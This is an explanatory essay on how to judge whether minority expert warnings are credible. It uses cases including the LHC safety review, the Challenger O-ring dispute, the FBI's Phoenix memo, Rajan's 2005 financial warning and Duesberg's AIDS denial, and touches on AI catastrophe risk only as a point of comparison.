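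CERN, the European physics laboratory that runs the collider, asked five physicists to review the danger. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) argued that cosmic rays, which are particles from space, had already caused such collisions on Earth many times. Cosmic rays with energies at least as high as the collider's hit each square centimetre of the Earth about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ times per second. Multiplying that by the Earth's surface area (5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres) and age (about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds) gives more than 3 × 10²² collisions. CERN expected about 10¹⁷ in each of the collider's two main detectors over the whole project, so cosmic rays had already produced as many collisions on Earth as roughly 100,000 such projects would.

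A serious objection was that anything a cosmic ray creates is moving fast and might fly straight through the Earth, while a black hole made in the collider could be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues replied that electrically charged black holes would stop inside the Earth or the Sun, and both have survived. Uncharged ones could pass through the Earth, but neutron stars and white dwarfs are dense enough to stop them, and they have survived too. The physicists also expected any tiny black hole to evaporate almost at once, though nobody had observed that process.

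LHC Closer's *Black holes* reports that four of the five reviewers worked at CERN and that some critics accused the laboratory of playing down the danger. A separate panel of CERN's scientific policy committee, which included the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, examined and endorsed the review. Critics could still question that panel's independence, but anyone could check the argument about the stars without trusting CERN.

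CERN's collider has now run for many years without harming the Earth. The warnings did not lead CERN to weaken the machine, so precaution does not explain the outcome. Luck is harder to rule out, because nobody would have been alive to report a disaster. The survival of dense stars is therefore better evidence, because astronomers would still be here to notice if high-energy collisions had destroyed them.

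### Four false alarms out of 88

These six cases, three successes and three failures, don't show how often minority warnings prove right. A larger collection comes from a debate about the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should sometimes act against a suspected danger before anyone has proved it. Critics say the principle leads to needless regulation. Hansen and Tickner tested that claim in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter written for the European Environment Agency. They searched books and articles, interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, then compared each with reviews by scientific bodies such as the World Health Organization.

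| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The danger was real | 28 | Acid rain, ozone loss, second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| Scientists had not settled the question | 32 | Mobile phones, genetically modified organisms |
| Somebody raised an alarm, but governments never regulated | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism, coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
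| Reducing the danger could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| The alarm was false | 4 | Swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation, southern corn leaf blight |

Even in this collection, Hansen and Tickner found the danger clearly real in only 28 of 88 cases, or 32 percent. They counted four cases, or 4.5 percent, as false alarms, but that does not mean about 95 percent of warnings are right.

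The bigger problem is that most of the cases came from a handful of books and articles, several by authors who thought that society overreacts to risk. Suppose a campaigner lists 88 convictions that he believes were unjust, and a review finds that only four were. We learn that most of his accusations were weak, but not how often courts convict innocent people. We learn even less about how often the police suspect the wrong person, because most suspects never reach a court. Similarly, most scientific warnings never lead to regulation, and many fade away before anyone calls them false alarms.

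Critics had every reason to pick their best examples, so if only four in the collection hold up, governments may rarely regulate dangers that do not exist. But Hansen and Tickner go too far when they conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with real dangers that governments neglected, because they did not count the neglected dangers in the same way.

Their definition also kept the number of false alarms low. A case counted only if a government had regulated and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", which they set at 67 percent, that the danger was absent. This excluded the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, which most people would call a harmful false alarm. Large studies found no link, and many British parents refused the vaccine because of the claim.

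Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier version of the analysis for classifying risks as real too easily. He objected, for example, to treating regulators' deliberately cautious upper estimates as true values. He argued that criteria like these could label even nonexistent risks "real". Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently but remain confident that few of the alarms were false.

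Some of the 88 warnings did not come from a minority. In January 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one. The strain resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. Experts who met President Ford voted unanimously for vaccinating the whole country. One member of the government's vaccine advisory committee had suggested stockpiling the vaccine until the danger became clearer, but the committee never formally discussed the idea.

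About 40 million people had the vaccine before officials halted the programme because of reports linking it to a rare nerve disease. By mid-December there were 107 reported cases of the disease, including six deaths. The expected epidemic never came. In this case the majority was alarmed and the cautious minority was right. Hansen and Tickner point out that the decision was still defensible, given what scientists knew at the time and how many people a pandemic could have killed. They concluded that officials should listen to dissent and not suggest a consensus that does not exist.

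### Why the dissenters people remember were usually right

The European Environment Agency's first collection of cases, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), was biased in the other direction. It covered 14 well-known hazards, including radiation, asbestos and CFCs. According to Hansen and Tickner, all of its case studies described early warnings that nobody had acted on. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received no suitable ones. The people who raised the alarm were right in every case because the editors had chosen hazards that were already known to be real.

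Popular memory has a similar bias. Molina and Rowland shared a Nobel Prize in 1995, and Stewart's admirers tell her story as one of courage against the establishment. Scientists whose minority warnings proved wrong rarely get prizes or biographies. People defending a dissenter tend to mention Galileo and seldom mention the scientists who denied that HIV causes AIDS, though they also defied the majority.

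Selective memory can make minority warnings seem right far more often than they are. Suppose minorities of scientists issue 1,000 warnings, of which 50 prove right, and people remember 40 of the correct warnings but only 10 of the 950 mistaken ones. Then 80 percent of the remembered warnings were right, compared with 5 percent of all the warnings.

People can also remember a single person's predictions selectively. Browning's admirers praised the forecasts that came true, such as a drought in 1988, and overlooked those that did not. He also claimed to have predicted the San Francisco earthquake of October 1989. A tape of his talk showed that he had said only that there would probably be several earthquakes above magnitude 6 around the world, and perhaps a volcano or two. About two earthquakes that large happen each week worldwide, so this was a safe guess. David Stewart told reporters that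 people could not ignore Browning's "batting record", but that record should also count the forecasts that failed.

Selective memory can also mislead in the other direction. Someone who reads only about Ehrlich, Browning and the collider may conclude that alarmed scientists are always wrong. Most of Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases came from writers who were collecting examples of overreaction, and who wrongly included ozone loss and second-hand smoke. Research on warnings inside organisations is selective too, because investigators usually look for an ignored warning only after a disaster.

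### What a fair sample would need

A fair estimate would start from a list made before anyone knew the outcomes. Allan Mazur, a researcher at Syracuse University, came closer to this than most. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes his study of 31 public controversies about technology between 1948 and 1971. An earlier researcher, Edward Lawless, had compiled the list, so Mazur could not choose cases to suit his conclusion. He judged each warning using about 30 more years of evidence. Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing conventional work at orthodox institutions were true more than twice as often as warnings from officials or citizen campaigners.

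This is better evidence than a collection of famous stories, but it has limits. Lawless picked issues that had become public controversies, so the list leaves out warnings that nobody noticed. The list is also small. Even if about half of 31 warnings were true, the 95 percent confidence interval for the rate among all such warnings would run from about a third to two-thirds. Mazur also did not set out to study minority views, so a warning from a respected scientist could have had most of the field behind it.

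To estimate how often minority warnings are right, researchers would have to know how many experts shared each warning when it was made. Nobody surveyed chemists about ozone in 1974 or doctors about X-rays in 1956, so we call those warnings minority views mainly because prominent people disputed them. The share also depends on which experts are counted. The 239 signatories of the COVID-19 appeal came from several fields, and their view may have been much more common among aerosol physicists than among infection-control doctors. Because of the AI Impacts surveys, we know much more about how many AI researchers are alarmed than about how many experts shared any of these earlier warnings. The alarmed share of AI researchers is also far larger than the share of seismologists who supported Browning.

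Researchers would also need rules for deciding when a warning has failed. They would have to wait long enough, since someone who judged Molina and Rowland in 1984 might have wrongly counted them as alarmists. They would need a separate category for dangers that people averted, and evidence that each danger was real before anyone acted. Without that evidence, any forecaster whose prediction failed could claim that the warning had prevented the disaster.

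Even a perfect sample of past warnings would be hard to apply to AI. It could not include a correct warning of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. Also, most of the alarmed researchers give catastrophe a probability such as 10 percent, and a single outcome cannot show whether such an estimate was right. If a hundred independent warnings each correctly put the risk at 10 percent, about ten of the disasters would happen, and the other ninety warnings would look like false alarms to anyone who forgot the stated probability.

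## Why were insiders' warnings ignored before disasters?

Alice Stewart and Sherwood Rowland had years to win over other scientists in public, but someone who sees danger inside an organisation may have only hours or weeks to persuade the few colleagues with the power to act. Inquiries, hearings and speeches record in detail the warnings that insiders gave before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008. These cases only partly fit the popular story of a few far-sighted experts whom the majority ignored.

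### The night before Challenger

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets was a stack of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. On 27 January 1986, the day before launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that the temperature in Florida might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. On the coldest previous launch, a year earlier, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C). In *Telecon Meeting*, Boisjoly recalls inspecting the boosters from that flight, where gas had blown past the first ring. He says the memory drove him to try to stop this launch.

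The engineers made their case to NASA in a teleconference that evening, which the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later reconstructed from testimony. Boisjoly explained that rubber hardens in the cold, and that sealing a joint with a cold ring was like pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. Thiokol's tests supported him. When engineers squeezed a ring and then widened the gap about as fast as a real joint opens, the ring stayed in contact with the metal at 100°F. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F.

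NASA's booster managers objected. George Hardy said he was "appalled", but that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, argued that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight. Someone pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a launch at 75°F. When asked to put a number on his concern, Boisjoly said he could not.

Thiokol's team asked for five minutes to confer privately and took thirty. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept objecting. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad for the managers, Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot, and each stopped when he saw that he wasn't persuading them. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, agreed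 to recommend launch. The next morning Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard.

### How nearly all the engineers became "some"

Opposition to the launch was not a minority view among Thiokol's engineers. Boisjoly testified that none of them spoke in favour of launching, before or after the break. The commission concluded that the managers overruled them at NASA's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Counting the experts in the room would not have changed the decision, because the engineers had no vote.

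Knowing how many engineers objected might have changed the minds of people outside the room. William Lucas directed the NASA centre responsible for the boosters. At about five on the morning of the Challenger launch, he heard that some people at Thiokol had been concerned about the weather, but that the matter was settled. The commission's chairman later asked whether it would have changed his view to know that the engineers had opposed the flight "almost to a man". Lucas said he was certain it would. "Some people" was accurate, but it made nearly unanimous opposition sound like the concern of a few. Four officials closer to the launch decision testified that they had not known of any objection.

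Counting objections on the call would also have been misleading. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed with Thiokol's new recommendation, nobody spoke. Boisjoly still disagreed, but he thought he had made his case and that managers were entitled to decide.

The engineers at NASA were less united than those at Thiokol. Hardy discussed the data with several advisers during the break and said none of them read it differently from him, but the commission found that at least some engineers at his centre shared Thiokol's doubts. A poll of every engineer on the call might have shown a divided group.

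A separate warning lost its force as people passed it on. Ice covered the launch tower that morning, and Rocco Petrone, head of the shuttle division at Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told his staff in Florida to make sure NASA understood that launching was unsafe. One of them told NASA that Rockwell could not assure that it was safe to fly. Arnold Aldrich, who led the NASA meeting, remembered hearing about a small extra risk that nobody could quantify. The ice did not cause the accident.

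### Would a better chart have stopped the launch?

Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of data, argued in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that Thiokol's engineers had the right answer but presented it badly. He plotted on one graph the temperature and O-ring damage of earlier flights, and thought that nobody who saw it would have launched.

The commission had made a similar point. The night before launch, managers compared only the flights with damaged O-rings, which had taken place at 53 to 75°F and showed no obvious pattern. A pattern appears when the undamaged flights are added. The table counts damage to the joints between segments, the kind that failed.

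| Flights before Challenger | Damaged, at 63°F or below | Damaged, at 66°F or above |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 20 |
| The 15 from February 1984 onwards | 4 of 4 | 2 of 11 |

The second row, counted from the commission's list of flights, takes account of another possible cause. In early 1984 NASA began testing these joints for leaks at a higher pressure, which could blow holes in the putty that protected the rings. All four cold launches came after that change, so the tests might explain part of the pattern in the first row. But if temperature had made no difference, all four cold launches would have been among the six damaged ones by chance only about one time in ninety. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the commission drew its line between cold and warm after seeing the damage.

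In a 2002 paper with the philosopher Wade Robison and two other colleagues, Boisjoly replied that Tufte had misjudged what the engineers knew. They wrote that his graph used temperatures the engineers did not have that night and mixed ring temperatures with air temperatures. They also wrote that it tracked damage in general, when the engineers were mainly worried about gas getting past a ring before it had sealed.

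The engineers have the stronger argument about that evening. But a year had passed since the cold launch, and the commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had carefully analyzed damage and temperature in that time. Even a clear graph might not have changed the outcome. Lund testified that he normally had to show that the boosters were ready to fly, but that evening he felt he had to prove they would fail. No graph of 24 successful flights could have proved that, especially for rings at about 31°F, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier launch. However, Hardy had said he would not launch against Thiokol's advice, so Lund only had to repeat his recommendation, and a clear graph might have helped him do so.

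### How damage became normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a longer-term explanation, the normalisation of deviance, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). A group notices that something is not behaving as expected, decides it can live with the problem, and then treats it as normal when judging the next one. Because each step is small, the group can end up taking a reckless risk without anyone intending to.

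The boosters' designers did not expect hot gas to touch the O-rings. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into one of them. Engineers later calculated that the damage could not exceed 0.090 inches and showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing could still seal, so NASA kept flying. In April 1985, gas burned 0.171 inches into a ring in another kind of joint, nearly twice the calculated maximum, and damaged the backup ring as well. Mulloy formally restricted further launches, then waived the restriction for each of the next six flights.

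Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared this to Russian roulette, in which each survival makes the next shot seem safer. The shuttle's 24 successful launches were weak evidence that the joint was safe. Even if each launch had a one-in-twenty chance of failing, all 24 would have succeeded about 29 percent of the time.

The people who warned about the O-rings had also helped make the damage seem normal. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned his managers of "a catastrophe of the highest order", but he still thought flights at ordinary temperatures were acceptable. Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager who argued from Florida that night against launching, had asked NASA in December to mark the O-ring problem as closed, although Thiokol was still trying to fix it. NASA's managers had heard for years that the damage was tolerable, so it is easier to understand why they resisted when Thiokol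 told them, the evening before a launch, that it no longer was.

Vaughan argued that managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, not broken them to meet a schedule. One finding of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident is hard to reconcile with that. The rules required Mulloy's centre to report the launch restriction to the next level of management, but officials at that level apparently never heard of it.

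### A memo marked "routine"

On 10 July 2001, Kenneth Williams, an FBI agent in Phoenix, Arizona, sent headquarters a memo that almost nobody read. He had noticed that an unusual number of people under investigation for links to Islamic extremism were studying aviation in Arizona, and he suspected that Osama bin Laden was sending students to the United States to prepare for attacks on civil aviation. He asked headquarters to consider contacting aviation schools around the country, seeking access to the visa records of the schools' foreign students, and sharing his theory with other intelligence agencies.

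The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2005) describes what happened next. Williams marked the memo "routine" because he knew of no specific plot. His office did not enter it in the FBI's computer system until 27 July. Three days later an assistant at headquarters assigned it to an analyst, who thought it belonged with the bin Laden unit. An analyst there agreed to look into it when she had time. On 7 August the first analyst closed the assignment, though nobody had done the research. The second analyst e-mailed the memo to a colleague in another office, who did not reply. She then went back to more urgent cases and had not returned to the memo by 11 September.

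No manager at headquarters read the memo before the attacks. One manager heard a brief description of it and agreed that it needed more research. The FBI's only researcher doing broader analysis of bin Laden had moved to another unit in July.

Most of the few experts who read the memo were unconvinced. An agent on the bin Laden squad in New York thought that the link between bin Laden and Williams's main suspect was "tenuous, at best", and that Middle Easterners commonly trained at American flight schools. The analyst in the bin Laden unit had similar doubts. Neither told Williams, so he never had a chance to answer their doubts. The inspector general thought the New York agent should have replied, even if only to disagree.

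Williams was thinking of people who might learn how to sabotage an aircraft or where to hide a bomb on one, so he was also not predicting what happened. His memo contained nothing about the hijackers, and the inspector general could not say that handling it better would have uncovered the plot.

Officials also had a wider disagreement about al-Qaeda that was not openly debated. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight — and Hindsight*, Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, described it to the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, a week before the attacks. He wrote that some officials saw al-Qaeda as a nuisance that killed about twenty Americans every two years or so, while others saw it as the leading edge of a far more dangerous movement. The commission found that nobody had forced an open debate by asking for a formal estimate.

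### Signals and noise

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter gave the best-known explanation of such failures in *Pearl Harbor* (1962). She argued that American officials had many clues that Japan was about to attack in December 1941, but they received them among many more that pointed elsewhere. She called the useful clues signals and the rest noise. After an attack, people know which clues mattered and find it hard to believe that anyone missed them.

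US officials received many vague or misleading threat reports in 2001. According to the 9/11 Commission, in May alone a man walked into an FBI office and claimed there were plans to attack London, Boston and New York, and a caller told an American embassy that bin Laden's supporters would attack the United States with "high explosives". One unit chief at FBI headquarters looked through 30 to 45 memos a day. Even the clues about aircraft suggested different kinds of attack. In 1998 the FBI had heard about an alleged plan to fly a plane full of explosives from Libya into the World Trade Center, and an FBI pilot in Oklahoma had suggested that terrorists might use light planes to spread chemicals.

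Even a very good reader would struggle under these conditions. Suppose 1,000 memos reach headquarters and one concerns a real plot. The reader recognises a real plot 90 percent of the time and wrongly flags only 5 percent of the other memos. She will flag about 50 harmless memos and probably the real one, so each flagged memo has less than a 2 percent chance of being real. Following up all of them could still be worthwhile, given what is at stake, but the FBI did not have the staff to do it.

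Noise explains much less about Challenger, because the engineers' objection was the main subject of a conference that lasted more than two hours, and the NASA managers responsible for the boosters heard all of it.

### Two warnings about finance

In May 1998 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, issued a document called a concept release, asking whether it should change its rules for over-the-counter derivatives. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, and over-the-counter derivatives are traded privately, outside an exchange. POGO's *How Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives* describes the release as a sort of trial balloon for regulation.

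Brooksley Born, the regulator's head, met opposition the same day. Treasury Secretary Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Greenspan and Securities and Exchange Commission chairman Levitt (1998) announced their "grave concerns" in *Joint Statement* and questioned whether her agency had the authority to act. The Treasury then proposed a law to restrain the agency. Born (1998) objected in *Testimony of Brooksley Born* that the law would prevent it from responding to emergencies in part of the market.

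Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund, nearly collapsed that autumn after heavy losses, some on derivatives, but Born still lost the argument over regulating these contracts. She left in 1999, and with no dissenter remaining, a working group of regulators agreed on the issue. A committee chairman at a later U.S. Senate hearing described the group's "unanimous findings." In 2000 Congress exempted most of the contracts from regulation.

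The heads of the other three main agencies opposed Born, but much of the dispute was about law rather than danger. The SEC argued that ordinary swaps, a common type of derivative, were not futures and so lay outside her agency's control. It added that the industry overwhelmingly agreed, though the industry also had an interest in avoiding regulation. Born did not predict the 2008 crisis, but she was right that regulators needed to know more about the derivatives market. In 2008 the insurer AIG needed a government rescue after selling huge amounts of one kind of derivative. Nobody can show that her rules would have prevented it.

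Raghuram Rajan, the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, described a danger much closer to the one that materialised. In August 2005, he presented *The Greenspan Era* (2005) at a meeting of central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, devoted to Greenspan's legacy. He argued that fund managers gain a lot when they beat their rivals and lose less when they do badly, which tempts them to take hidden risks that rarely go wrong but are disastrous when they do. For example, a manager who sells guarantees against a borrower's default can collect fees and look skilful for years, until the borrower defaults. Managers also copy one another, because nobody stands out if everyone loses together. Rajan worried that banks were keeping the most complicated risks for themselves and might be unable to supply cash in a crisis.

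Kohn (2005), then a Federal Reserve governor, replied in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* from the perspective of what he called the "Greenspan doctrine" of faith in private interest and technological change. According to The Week's *How an Indian predicted at Jackson Hole a future danger* (2026), Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, dismissed Rajan's warnings as misguided or Luddite.

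Rajan seems to have been in a minority in that room, though nobody polled economists in general. He said only that recent changes "may" have created a "greater (albeit still small)" chance of a catastrophic meltdown. People who say he predicted the crisis overstate his warning, just as headlines overstated AI researchers' views by changing "plausible" to "will."

The fact that a crisis happened supported him only modestly. Suppose he put the chance of a meltdown at 3 percent a year and his critics put it at 1 percent. Because a meltdown was three times as likely on his view, a listener who had given the two sides even odds should move to three to one in his favour. The stronger evidence is that the crisis developed much as he had described, with hidden risks coming to light and banks running short of cash.

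### Knowing how the story ended

People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some were told how it had supposedly ended, and they rated that ending as more likely than people who had not been told did. When he asked them to answer as if they did not know the ending, they still could not ignore it.

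The same bias affects how we judge the people who ignored these warnings. Leon Ray, a NASA engineer, called the booster joint's design unacceptable in 1977, and a memo he wrote the next year warned of "catastrophic failure". Twenty-four shuttle flights then returned safely. We know that Ray was right, but a manager in 1985 could have seen him as someone who had been raising false alarms for eight years.

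Officials who say they would have acted if they had known more may also be mistaken. Lucas told the commission that he would have had a different attitude if he had heard that week's testimony before the launch. But that testimony came from people who already knew the joint had failed. Documents from before a disaster are a better guide to what people could have known. In his memo of July 1985, Boisjoly named the joint, explained how it could fail and said that people would die.

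### Could anyone recognise a sound warner in advance?

Richard Clarke, whose own warnings about al-Qaeda had failed to move the government, later tried to work out which warners deserve attention. In *Warnings* (2017), he and R. P. Eddy studied people who had correctly foreseen disasters and called them Cassandras, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. They concluded that these people tended to be proven technical experts who relied on data, questioned accepted views and thought unconventionally. They also tended to be anxious, to feel personally responsible for preventing the disaster, and to put others off with their manner. Clarke and Eddy also looked at the warning itself, the critics and the officials who had to decide, and noted that people find it hard to take seriously a danger that has never happened before.

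Boisjoly fits much of this description, Rajan fits some of it, and Williams fits less well. Williams had almost ten years' experience of terrorism cases, but nearly all of it concerned a group with no connection to bin Laden, and he offered a hunch rather than data.

Clarke and Eddy drew the list from people they already knew to be right. A trait helps identify sound warnings only if it is more common among people whose warnings prove right than among those whose warnings prove wrong, and studying successes alone cannot show that. Paul Ehrlich, who wrongly predicted mass starvation in the 1970s, was a trained scientist who used figures, challenged conventional opinion and felt a duty to speak out. The list might still rule out some mistaken warners, such as Iben Browning, who forecast the earthquake that never came and lacked the technical expertise the list requires.

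Even a trait that is more common among warners who are right may not help much in identifying them. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 warners are right, and that 90 percent of those 50 have a certain trait, compared with 60 percent of the other 950. Then 615 warners have the trait, and 45 of them are right. Learning that a warner has the trait should raise our estimate of the chance that she is right from 5 percent to about 7 percent.

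Clarke and Eddy also profiled people whose warnings had not yet been proved right or wrong, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone. Testing their list would mean rating many such people now, including those who seem foolish, and waiting to see who was right.

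## How can people tell a credible minority from a fringe?

Clarke and Eddy looked for the personal traits of people whose warnings came true. Philosophers have studied the more general question of how someone who cannot judge a scientific dispute herself can decide which experts to believe. Their criteria should help separate a credible minority from a fringe, meaning dissenters whose claims fail their field's tests of evidence, whatever their credentials.

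### Tests for people who are not experts

The American philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, listed five kinds of evidence that a newcomer could use when two experts contradict each other:

- the arguments that each expert gives for her own view and against her rival's
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what other experts think of their competence, including their degrees and professional qualifications
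- interests and biases that might have shaped their views
- their track records

Newcomers have trouble judging experts by their arguments because they usually cannot check the facts the arguments rest on, but they can follow how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more. Goldman calls this a delicate test, since a practised debater can sound well informed without being so.

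Track records are easier to use than they seem, because a claim that only specialists can assess today may be one that anyone can check later. Goldman's example is a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130. Few people can judge it now, but on that day anyone in the city will be able to see whether it was right.

In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, Elizabeth Anderson (2011) proposed criteria that someone with a high-school education and web access could use to judge an expert's competence, honesty and willingness to answer criticism. She ranks competence in eight levels, from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, to the leaders of the field in question. For honesty, she lists warning signs such as conflicts of interest and quotations out of context.

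Her most distinctive test is whether a person answers criticism. For example, someone who denies evolution says there are no transitional fossils between species. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils that runs from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the denier repeats that there are no transitional fossils. Even a person who knows nothing about fossils can see that the denier has not answered. If he had said that two of the animals were reptiles, he would have been wrong, but he would have passed this test because he had given an answer.

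Some philosophers doubt that such tests can work. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that they won't reliably lead someone who is unsure to a better-justified judgement.

### When three experts outweigh ten

The number of experts on each side is often the easiest evidence to find, but Goldman thinks it is easy to misread. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion, because they would agree with him whether or not he was right.

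Bayes' rule shows how much independence can matter. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to call a chemical dangerous if it is dangerous than if it is not. Her warning doubles the odds of danger, and warnings from three experts who each ran their own experiment multiply the odds by eight. Now suppose ten equally reliable experts say the chemical is safe, but nine of them are repeating what the tenth told them. Together the ten only halve the odds. The odds of danger are still four times what they were at the start, although ten of the thirteen experts call the chemical safe.

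This can happen even if the nine don't copy every time. An expert who follows a colleague's opinion 80 percent of the time, or 40 percent, adds nothing if he is as likely to follow her when she is wrong as when she is right. He adds something if he would have caught some of her mistakes, perhaps because he checked her reasoning for errors before agreeing.

### What people go by in practice

People are poor at noticing whether experts reached their views independently. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reported four experiments in which people were as confident in a conclusion when several reports relied on one original source as when the sources were independent. Psychologists at the University of New South Wales later found that explaining how the original sources had reached their conclusions reduced this illusion (*How can we get better at telling misinformation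 from reliable expert consensus?*, 2022).

People notice credentials but interpret them in the light of their own values. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2010), in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, showed Americans photographs and strong academic credentials of fictional authors, then asked whether each was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert. When an author said that global warming was a high risk, 89 percent of people who favoured equality and collective action agreed that he was, compared with 23 percent of those who favoured hierarchy and individualism. When equally qualified authors called the risk low, 51 percent of the first group and 86 percent of the second agreed. If people judge AI researchers the same way, Hinton's Nobel Prize will persuade mainly those whose values already incline them to accept his warning.

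Funding is a useful clue. Goldman cites a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. But people can give funding too much weight. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues gave American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors trusted a trial less if a drug company had paid for it, even when its design was rigorous.

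Confidence also impresses people, at least at first. In 2004 Paul Price and Eric Stone showed people the forecasts of two financial analysts, and most preferred the one who gave more extreme probabilities, although he was overconfident. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues found in 2007 that mock jurors lost faith in a confident witness after she turned out to be wrong about something she had been sure of. An AI researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99 percent may therefore sound more expert than one who says 10 percent, and audiences will have few chances to learn which was overconfident.

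### Two quotations beside a table

News reports often give readers both a count of experts and a comment from each side. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether the comments distort what people learn from the count. In three versions of an experiment, about 800 Americans estimated the overall scores of films on a review site. Everyone saw how many critics had given each film a good, mixed or bad review. Some also read an excerpt from the most favourable review and one from the least favourable, labelled as such.

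Those two excerpts made people slightly worse at distinguishing films that critics agreed were good from films that critics disagreed about. The effect was 0.59 standard deviations when participants had to rate each excerpt, and so could not skip it, and about 0.3 in the other two versions.

In the version with the largest effect, people who read the two extreme reviews also thought critics agreed less in general. They rated agreement 2.5 on average, compared with 3.6 among people who saw only the counts and 4.5 among people who read two middling reviews. All three groups saw the same counts, so both pairs of reviews changed how united the critics seemed.

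Koehler then showed 402 people the views of a panel of leading economists on one of four statements. On a carbon tax, for example, 93 percent of the economists agreed with the statement and 2 percent disagreed, but on the minimum wage the split was 38 to 36, with the rest uncertain. On the two subjects where the panel was nearly united, reading comments from one economist on each side made people see less agreement and made them less likely to think that the experts agreed enough to guide government policy. The comments made little difference on the two subjects that divided the panel.

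Koehler did not test scientific subjects, but Northwestern University's *Northwestern research finds ‘bothsidesism’ in journalism undermines science* (2022) reports that this kind of coverage can also make people doubt the consensus on climate change. Researchers are about as divided on AI catastrophe as the economists were on the minimum wage, so quoting one comment from each side would not hide a strong consensus. But the film experiment suggests that a debate between the extremes could still mislead people, and that quoting two researchers who both say 5 percent could make the field look more united than it is.

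### An eminent virologist who was wrong

Peter Duesberg would have impressed anyone who went by credentials. He was a molecular biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, and in 1970 he and Peter Vogt found the first cancer genes in viruses. The US National Academy of Sciences elected him in 1986, according to Hehlmann (2026), in *Prof. Peter Duesberg*. A year later he published a paper concluding that HIV was not sufficient to cause AIDS. *HIV Denial in the COVID Era* traces the start of an organised denial movement to that paper.

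In 1987 Duesberg could seem to belong to a credible minority. Scientists understood little about how HIV caused disease, he had mapped the genes of the virus family that includes HIV, and he made his case in a scientific journal. However, *Commentary on “Questioning the HIV–AIDS Hypothesis”* points out that he never did any research on HIV itself. That puts him lower on Anderson's ladder than the people who did.

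Later evidence contradicted Duesberg, who blamed AIDS on recreational drugs and, in people with haemophilia, on the clotting products they received. In 1995 Sarah Darby and colleagues compared British haemophiliacs who had caught HIV from contaminated clotting products with others who had not. Among those with severe haemophilia, about 8 in 1,000 uninfected patients died each year, but the rate among infected patients rose to 81 in 1,000. Duesberg responded by blaming AZT, an early HIV drug. From 1996 doctors gave many more patients combinations of such drugs. If the drugs had been causing AIDS, deaths should have risen. Instead, the American death rate from HIV fell by nearly half between 1996 and 1997, and Duesberg still did not change his mind.

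Duesberg's case shows a gap in Anderson's test of whether people answer criticism. He wrote replies for years, unlike the denier in her example, who merely repeated the same claims. He failed because no result seemed able to change his mind. A newcomer could have seen this most easily from his track record, since noticing that deaths had fallen required no knowledge of virology.

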